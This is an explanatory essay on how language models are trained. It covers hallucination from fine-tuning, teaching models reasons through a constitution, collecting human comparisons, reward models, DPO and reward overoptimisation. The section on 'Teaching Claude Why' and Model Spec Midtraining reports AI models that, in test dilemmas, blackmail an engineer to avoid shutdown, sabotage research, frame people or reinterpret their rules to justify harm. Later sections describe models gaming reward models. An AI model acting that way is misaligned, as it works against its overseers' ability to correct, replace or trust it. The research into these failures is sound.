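An example answer can do harm if it contains facts the model doesn't know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the question "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the model in the study answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas. Fine-tuning on the correct answer pushes the model to state something it has no basis for. A common conjecture is that many such examples teach a model a general habit of naming a plausible place whether or not it knows the right one.

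To test whether such examples do damage, Gekhman and colleagues asked a Google model thousands of factual questions, each with several different prompts. They counted an answer as unknown if the model never produced it. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown answers and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the known answers quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. As it learned the unknown ones, it got worse at questions it could previously answer. A simple formula fitted the results well:

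$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here accuracy is in per cent, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

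Either stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. Training on facts that the model got right under some prompts and wrong under others gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training on facts that it always got right (40.5%). This result could help people choose examples, although nobody has shown that it applies to jokes.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage, a drop of about 15 percentage points, but explained it differently. They taught models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others with random codes for names. If the harm came from learning to guess, both kinds of place should have caused it, since the models knew nothing about either. But with a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real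 places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most four.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can disturb what the model has stored about Milan. They reduced a 15-point drop to about two points by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier version. The penalty also worked on a standard set of instructions and answers.

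Interference explains why models lose facts, but they may also learn to guess. Both experiments mainly measured accuracy. A model could keep every fact it had and still become more likely to guess when it lacks the answer.

Models differ widely in this willingness. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The guessing rate counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In late 2025, the rate was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

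A model can have a high guessing rate and still answer most questions correctly. One that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest is wrong on 10% of all questions. We also can't tell from these rates how much of the guessing comes from training on example answers, because these models go through many other kinds of training. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, argued in 2025 that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage models and their developers to favour guessing.

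Open-ended writing probably carries the same risk. If an example review quotes a novel the model has never read, the model may learn that good reviews contain quotations and start inventing them.

### Adding the reasons

Besides giving a model examples of what to do, a teacher can explain the reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly on a constitution, a document that describes the character and values it wants them to have. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company announced that it had replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for a few high-stakes cases.

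In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help by measuring how often models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

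Their simplest training set, about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, helped surprisingly little. The researchers then generated new examples with an added instruction, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The AI again behaved well in every example but now usually discussed the ethics of the situation too, and training on these examples worked far better.

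They also built a set in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. For example, the user might ask whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal. Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely.

| Training examples | Approximate size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
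| Good conduct with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users on dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

The advice set did as well as a set 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice set also scored best overall in a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had a weaker effect outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did.

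The comparison between good conduct with and without reasons does not isolate the effect of the reasons. The examples without reasons were the model's own ordinary answers, filtered for good behaviour. A model already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so by the loss formula it has little to learn from them. The added instruction produced answers that the model would not normally have written, so some of the improvement may have come from their being new and better rather than from the reasons. Rewriting the advice likewise improved everything about it at once. A better experiment would keep the conduct and the quality of the writing fixed and remove only the reasons.

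Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution directly, by training base models on AI-written documents that discuss it. The models learned its contents better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. The researchers' explanation, which resembles the conjecture about guessing, is that base models already learn facts from documents, whereas training them on an assistant's answers that contain unfamiliar information may teach them that assistants make things up. In one experiment, training on the documents together with stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

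### Two documents and the same lesson

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents of this kind in *Model Spec Midtraining* to show that identical examples can teach different lessons. They fine-tuned two copies of a small base model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap or because it is American, and the conversations were consistent with either reason.

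Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to liking American things. Afterwards, the first copy tended to choose cheaper items in fields such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these tendencies less strongly.

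Li and colleagues then tried the method on dilemmas similar to those of Kutasov and colleagues. They wrote a document about how a model should think about being replaced, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. One model misbehaved in 68% of cases at first. Fine-tuning on example conversations that included step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 48%. Training the model on texts about the document before this fine-tuning reduced it to 5%. For a second model, the three figures were 54%, 14% and 7%.

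A learner can draw different lessons from the same examples, and an explanation narrows the possibilities. If a cook tells an apprentice to take a pan off the heat because the garlic is about to burn, the apprentice knows that the instruction doesn't apply to a pan of boiling potatoes.

### Understanding or better coverage

The models in these experiments may have understood the reasons and worked out what followed from them, or the reasons may have covered more cases. A sentence explaining why nobody should use private information to threaten people applies to many more situations than one example of refusing to blackmail an engineer.

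If understanding means being able to explain something, apply it and extend it to unfamiliar cases, the most impressive evidence concerns unfamiliar cases. A model that had learned to advise other people behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself, even though the task had also changed from conversation to handling email with software tools. Resemblance between the training examples and the test does not easily explain this improvement.

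The models may still have learned something simpler than ethics, a useful habit of writing down the relevant considerations before deciding. After training on advice, a model in the blackmail test wrote out its options, called blackmail a betrayal of basic principles and accepted being shut down. Writing down the considerations first may turn an unfamiliar decision into several familiar ones, much as writing down the screenwriter's name helped a model answer a question about an award. If so, whether the habit works in a new case depends on whether the model has seen the relevant considerations before.

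Li and colleagues compared explanations with extra rules more directly. They expanded a document of five rules in two ways, once with explanations of the values behind the rules and once with many more detailed rules, keeping the length the same. Both versions reduced misconduct, so covering more situations clearly helps. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify doing harm. In one model this failure fell from 20% of cases to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. In the other, where it was already rare, it fell from 6% to 0% and 2% respectively. For one model, reading documents first no longer helped once the researchers gave it enough examples with written-out reasoning, though by then it hardly misbehaved with or without the documents.

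Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might learn to recite the constitution without absorbing it. They found that models that remembered its contents better also gave better answers to open questions about values and resorted to blackmail less, and concluded that the models had absorbed it to some degree. This correlation is modest evidence, since more or better documents could have improved all three results. They also found that a model's answers differed depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so it may have learned Claude's values without adopting them.

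Cases where the reason conflicts with the familiar pattern would be more informative. If a shortage made cream cheese more expensive than Brie, a model should switch to Brie if it had learned to value affordability, but not if it had only learned to like cream cheese.

Reasons may be harder to give for jokes than for ethics. People have written about why blackmail is wrong for centuries, and researchers can easily check whether a model does it. A comedian may be unable to explain why a joke works, or may explain it wrongly. A model trained on such explanations could learn to discuss jokes fluently without getting any better at writing them. But the comedian can usually still tell which of two versions is funnier, and a teacher can collect that judgement without asking for a reason.

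## Collecting human judgements of the model's work

Developers could ask a comedian to pick the funnier of two jokes, write a better one, or mark each out of ten. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. People also use marking scales differently, so one rater's six may be another's eight. When a rater compares two answers instead, any strictness that applies equally to both cancels out.

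Christiano and colleagues, who taught the simulated robot Hopper to do a backflip, found that in some tasks comparisons were easier to give than scores and just as useful. Their contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips.

### From choices to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and raters supply only choices. Engineers usually get from one to the other with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other:

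$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To build a reward model, engineers typically take a language model and replace its last layer, which gives the probabilities of the next token, with one that gives a single number. They then train it on $n$ comparisons to reduce the loss

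$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_i^{-}$ is the one she rejected.

Suppose the reward model scores one joke 3 and another 1. From this gap of 2, it predicts that people will choose the first joke 88% of the time. If a rater does choose it, the loss is 0.13, and training widens the gap a little. If she chooses the other joke, the loss is 2.13, and training narrows the gap by about seven times as much. When 88 out of 100 raters choose the first joke, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 2. The gap therefore comes to represent the share of raters who prefer the first joke.

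People also make careless mistakes, even when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a rater would choose a given option never went above 95%.

Liu, Shi and Sun point out that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, because adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A rater who sees two bad jokes still picks the better one, and her choice doesn't record that both were bad.

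### How much a comparison can carry

The contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This figure allows a rough estimate of how much information a comparison contains. Suppose that every pair has a verdict that all raters share, and that each rater independently matches it with probability $q$. Two raters agree when both match it or both miss it:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.84$$

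If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, a perfect rater's choice would carry one bit. A rater who is right 84% of the time provides

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

At this rate, 100,000 comparisons carry about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. That is the size of a plain-text file of about 750 words.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, provides a partial check on the assumption that raters err independently. Its raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, and its researchers did so at about the same rate. If errors were independent, taking the majority of three raters should have raised agreement with a researcher from 72% to about 79%. It rose to 77%, so the assumption looks roughly right for summaries, though this check can't detect errors that raters and researchers share.

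The estimate also treats every pair as equally hard. In the same study, researchers agreed 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, which works out to 0.23 and 0.49 bits per comparison. Comparisons can also carry overlapping information. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers implies six comparisons, but even a perfect ranking carries at most 4.6 bits because only 24 orders are possible.

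An example answer contains far more information than a comparison. If a comedian's joke is 30 tokens long and each token carries two bits, the joke carries 60 bits, as much as 165 comparisons.

### What a few kilobytes can do

Most of those 60 bits concern incidental wording, such as whether the goldfish is called Gerald or Susan. A comparison carries much less information, but that information is about which answer the rater prefers. A few bits can also be enough to select something the model already does. If a model has 50 ways of writing jokes and one of them is good, identifying that one takes 5.6 bits, which about 16 comparisons would supply in the ideal case.

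*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives some evidence that reinforcement learning can work with very little information. The company trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If the verdict on each attempt provides one bit, the run provided about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training a small add-on of three million parameters worked as well as training the entire model, as we would expect if there was little to store. But the add-on could store far more than 320,000 bits, so the experiment does not measure how much the model absorbed. It also used checkable answers instead of human opinions.

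Comparisons can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally. A few kilobytes of comparison data may be enough for that, if the raters actually pick the good jokes.

### What a choice leaves out

A comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Suppose model A writes slightly better jokes than model B on nine prompts, but on a tenth, A gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines. A wins nine of the ten comparisons, though most people would rather use B. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model people like best, because comparisons don't contain the information needed to weigh one prompt against another. The researchers also followed 100 held-out comparisons through a training run and found that the model got steadily worse on some of them, which means that training was already making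 trade-offs between prompts that nobody had chosen.

When raters compare two outputs, a lopsided vote indicates a strong preference if the raters have similar tastes and differ only by chance, because people waver more over close calls. But a vote of 60 to 40 could also come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives both cases the same gap in scores.

A choice also doesn't reveal the reason for it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that she wanted small classes rather than a name near the start of the alphabet, but the standard model treats both explanations as equally plausible. The researchers had a language model list possible reasons for choices and grouped them into ten themes, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional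 depth for films. After each choice, they showed people what the system had inferred and let them correct it. In two experiments with about 450 people each, restricting the system to these themes improved its predictions of people's other choices, and the corrections could improve them further.

Raters may also interpret their instructions in a way the collector did not intend. Suppose she asks for the better joke for an office party. She might mean the funnier joke or the one less likely to offend, and suppose these two readings lead to different choices on 10% of pairs. Anahtarci (2026) proves in *NL-PAC* that if the labels would look the same whichever reading she meant, no amount of data can guarantee an error below 5%. On the disputed pairs, any prediction matches at most one of the readings, so the learner's error rates under the two readings add up to at least 10%. One of them must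 therefore be at least 5%, however many labels the learner has.

Anahtarci developed the result for labels that come from AI models, but the argument applies to labels from any source. If all the raters silently assume that "better" means "funnier", for example, they could agree perfectly and the collector would have no sign that anything was wrong. More ratings from the same people would not help, but a clearer instruction would.

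### What raters reward

Raters' choices come without reasons, so researchers have to infer what raters reward by analysing many choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven widely used collections of comparisons. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so their results mostly concern open-ended tasks.

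Their method has three steps. First, software turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and learns to describe the difference using about four of 32 possible features. Next, a language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep only descriptions that also fit pairs the model has not seen. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

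Predictions based on these few features beat chance by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model's did when predicting raters' choices. In one collection, raters had also explained their choices. About 60% of their explanations matched at least one feature the software had found in the pair they judged, compared with 33% when features were picked at random.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
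|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct and on topic | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
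| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

People preferred direct answers and structured formatting in most collections, but other preferences conflicted. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots, but less likely in HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic. Training on HH-RLHF might therefore make a model more solemn even if its developer wanted a funnier one. Developers often mix several collections, so they may train a model on both preferences.

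These figures are correlations, and a model could learn the wrong preferences from some of them. Most Community Alignment raters lean to the centre or left, so they probably don't dislike sustainability. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that the subject was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability even when it is relevant. Raters' dislike of uncertainty could similarly train a model to sound more certain than it should. Other research has found that people favour familiar wording (typicality bias) and answers that flatter them (sycophancy).

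Changing a few labels can greatly affect a reward model. On Chatbot Arena, voters overwhelmingly preferred unsafe answers to refusals. When Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of these votes, a reward model trained on the resulting data chose the safe answer 46% of the time on a standard test, compared with 9% for the model they started from and 25% for chance. Reversing the votes did not harm the model's other scores.

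The answers raters choose from also limit what they can teach. A rater who prefers satire cannot show it if every joke she sees is a pun. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions but produced the answers differently. PRISM drew on 21 models, and its answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content.

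### Three psychiatrists

If conflicting preferences come from using casual raters, hiring experts should reduce them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree. Four AI models wrote 360 answers to messages invented to resemble those of people with mental-health problems. Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences.

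The raters still agreed poorly, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087, for how clearly the model stated its limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Raters disagreed most over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least for ADHD.

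In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient if it could not. B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help, and saw a safe but cold answer as a failure. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see, and therefore wanted it to say that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2 for stating limits. A thought it was enough to suggest professional help, and gave 170 answers a 4 on this quality. C gave 163 of those a 2.

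Three things limit what can be concluded from the low figures. This measure of agreement falls when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, a source of disagreement that comparisons would have removed. It also falls when the answers are similar in quality, as answers from four capable models may well be. Finally, three psychiatrists can't represent a profession. But the interviews give good evidence that A and C held different standards for stating limits, and neither more practice nor a better scale would obviously change that.

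### What an average teaches

Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the overall agreement figure from 0.27 to 0.53. This would be an improvement if the psychiatrists shared the same standards and their ratings differed only through random error. When they hold different standards, the average is steadier but may match nobody's opinion. If A scores an answer 4 and C scores it 2, the answer gets a 3, and a model learns that it is mediocre even though neither psychiatrist thinks so.

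Training on the average rating can also make the model follow one rater's rule instead of a compromise. If A doesn't mind explicit disclaimers, adding one raises the average, and training will spread C's rule to every answer. If B finds disclaimers cold, the outcome depends on how many points each rater adds or takes off. Either way, training settles how the chatbot talks to someone in distress without anyone having decided that it should talk that way.

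When people compare answers, the reward model averages their judgements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training on mixed opinions ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others.

Suppose 100 people compare three jokes in pairs. Sixty like a dark joke best, then a pun, then a knock-knock joke. The other 40 like the pun best, then the knock-knock joke, and can't stand the dark one. The dark joke beats the pun by 60 votes to 40. But overall, the dark joke wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and the pun wins 140, so the reward model scores the pun higher. Without the knock-knock joke, the dark joke would have come first.

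*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the match with Borda count is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and must generalise from one prompt to another. Still, the example suggests that training on pooled judgements favours jokes that nobody hates over jokes that many people love, which may suit a customer-service chatbot but is a poor way to train a model to write comedy.

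### Whom to ask, how many, and what to keep

The choice of raters determines whose taste the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked the results about as much, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of the people who trained it. A broader public might still differ. For jokes, the obvious raters are the intended audience. Experts are worth paying for where ordinary raters would miss errors, but they are still likely to disagree with one another.

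She also has to decide how many people should judge each pair. If raters share an underlying verdict and each reports it correctly 84% of the time, three opinions on one pair carry about 0.71 bits of information, while single opinions on three different pairs carry 1.09 in total, so collecting new pairs is more efficient. But with only one opinion per pair, it is much harder to find out whether raters do share a verdict.

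A sensible plan is to have several people judge a small sample, with each person judging some pairs twice. If a rater contradicts herself as often as she contradicts other people, the disagreement is probably noise, and a majority vote will reduce it. If she is consistent with herself but not with others, she and the others probably have different standards. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so they could not make this comparison and had to rely on the interviews.

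When experts' standards differ, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking the experts to state their approach before they start and keeping their ratings separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Choosing whom to weight is harder for a general chatbot, because its developer doesn't know who will use it. Jafari and colleagues also suggest having a person review cases on which the experts strongly disagree.

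Where raters disagree, a model can sometimes adapt to each user. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment raters prefer paragraphs to bullet points, while the majority strongly prefers bullet points. Learning this one preference from at most 16 of a rater's conversations slightly improved predictions of that rater's other choices. They recommend limiting such personalization to harmless matters such as formatting, because a model that adapted to each user's politics could create an echo chamber.

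Storing each judgement with a code for the rater takes little extra work and preserves the disagreement between raters. The developer can average the judgements later, but she can't recover the separate opinions from an average. She still has to decide eventually how to handle the disagreement, since the model has to give each user some answer.

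## Training the model to score well on human judgements

Once developers have a reward model, they can begin reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert, this stage mainly changes the model's style, with a smaller gain in capability. The mathematics of the method gives one reason to expect this.

### The objective and its best solution

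The objective combines the reward model's score with the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability in the starting model, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved. If a model starts out writing puns half the time and satire the other half, a shift to 90% satire incurs a penalty of $0.37\beta$.

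OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on a single answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

We can find the best possible $\pi$ exactly. For a fixed prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting both terms of the objective into one sum then gives

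$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best solution. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

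### Skipping the reward model

Rearranging the solution gives an answer's score in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The difference in scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a loss for each pair of a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

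$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The paper reports results as good as or better than those of existing methods, with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the method is also simpler to build and more stable. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones.

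### A joke the model almost never tells

Suppose a model writes puns 99% of the time and satire 1% of the time, and satire scores 2 points higher, which means people would choose it over a pun 88% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best solution raises satire to about 7% of the output. With $\beta = 0.5$, satire rises to 36%, and with $\beta = 0.1$, the model writes almost only satire.

Now suppose that the model writes satire once in a trillion attempts. To make up half the output, satire needs a lead of

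$$\beta \ln 10^{12} \approx 27.6\,\beta$$

With $\beta = 1$, people would have to prefer satire by about a trillion to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a lead of 2.76 is enough, which satire gets if 94% of people prefer it. A weak penalty is therefore not much of an obstacle in theory.

The harder obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model writes. If the model made ten million attempts, the chance that even one would be satire is about 1 in 100,000. In practice, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often the model gives answers it would already produce. Whether training on automatic checks has the same limit is a separate question.

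These probabilities have to refer to kinds of answer, since any particular 30-token joke has a probability of about one in $10^{18}$ if each token carries two bits of information. But rewarding one satirical joke also makes similar jokes more likely, because the same parameters produce them all.

### Going round again

Developers can loosen the limit by repeating the process. They sample answers from the trained model, collect new comparisons, update the reward model and train again. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the multiplications compound. Over ten equal rounds, the one-in-a-trillion joke needs a lead of only $2.76\beta$ in each.

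If the scores never changed, ten such rounds would have the same ideal result as one round with a tenth of the penalty. Repeating the process helps because people see answers that were too rare to appear before. A model might write deadpan satire once in a million attempts but a dry joke once in fifty. Rewarding the dry jokes could make deadpan satire common enough for raters to see it and reward it directly. This requires a series of intermediate jokes, each of which raters like better than the last.

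Repeated rounds of feedback and training don't loosen the limit on how far a model can move if the penalty is always measured from the original model. The summarisation researchers gathered data in several batches but measured the KL divergence from the same model each time, one trained to imitate example summaries. New comparisons could correct the reward model, but they didn't change the penalty.

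Repeatedly sampling a model's answers for training can also make them less varied. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that when the answers become less varied, so does the data for the model's next update. They found that variety fell more when they generated new answers throughout training than when they used a fixed set.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested the method on Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. In OpenAI's earlier attempt, raters had rewarded copying. This time the researchers gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking whether the raters' judgements matched their own. They collected about 65,000 comparisons.

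People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated example summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements did better still. It had learned to write longer summaries, but people preferred them about 65% of the time even after the researchers controlled for length.

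In one post, a man asked for advice about his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach. He had had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on a date. He summarized the post as "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which is easy to misread. The model's summary included both the cycling and the fact that this was his first ever date.

The posters were ordinary people summing up their own posts, so this result doesn't show that the model could beat a professional editor. The researchers also couldn't afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality example summaries, which might have narrowed the gap. However, without any training on news summaries, the larger model summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned to do so.

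The researchers then trained models with penalties of different strengths. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked less. Even the final reward model clearly favoured longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

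### How far a score can be pushed

Engineers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Measuring it precisely takes an enormous number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

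They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method, best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the small reward model and its data. With best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$. The researchers chose this curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

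Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model and only made training stop sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the score explain part of the pattern. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, then selecting for high scores selects equally for quality and noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real. But with well-behaved noise, true quality would still keep rising. It falls only if the reward model makes worse errors on the answers that training favours. A bias towards length could have this effect, because it does little harm among ordinary summaries but encourages padding once the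 model can write whatever scores best.

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that their curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Correcting for length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

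Gao and colleagues also found no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

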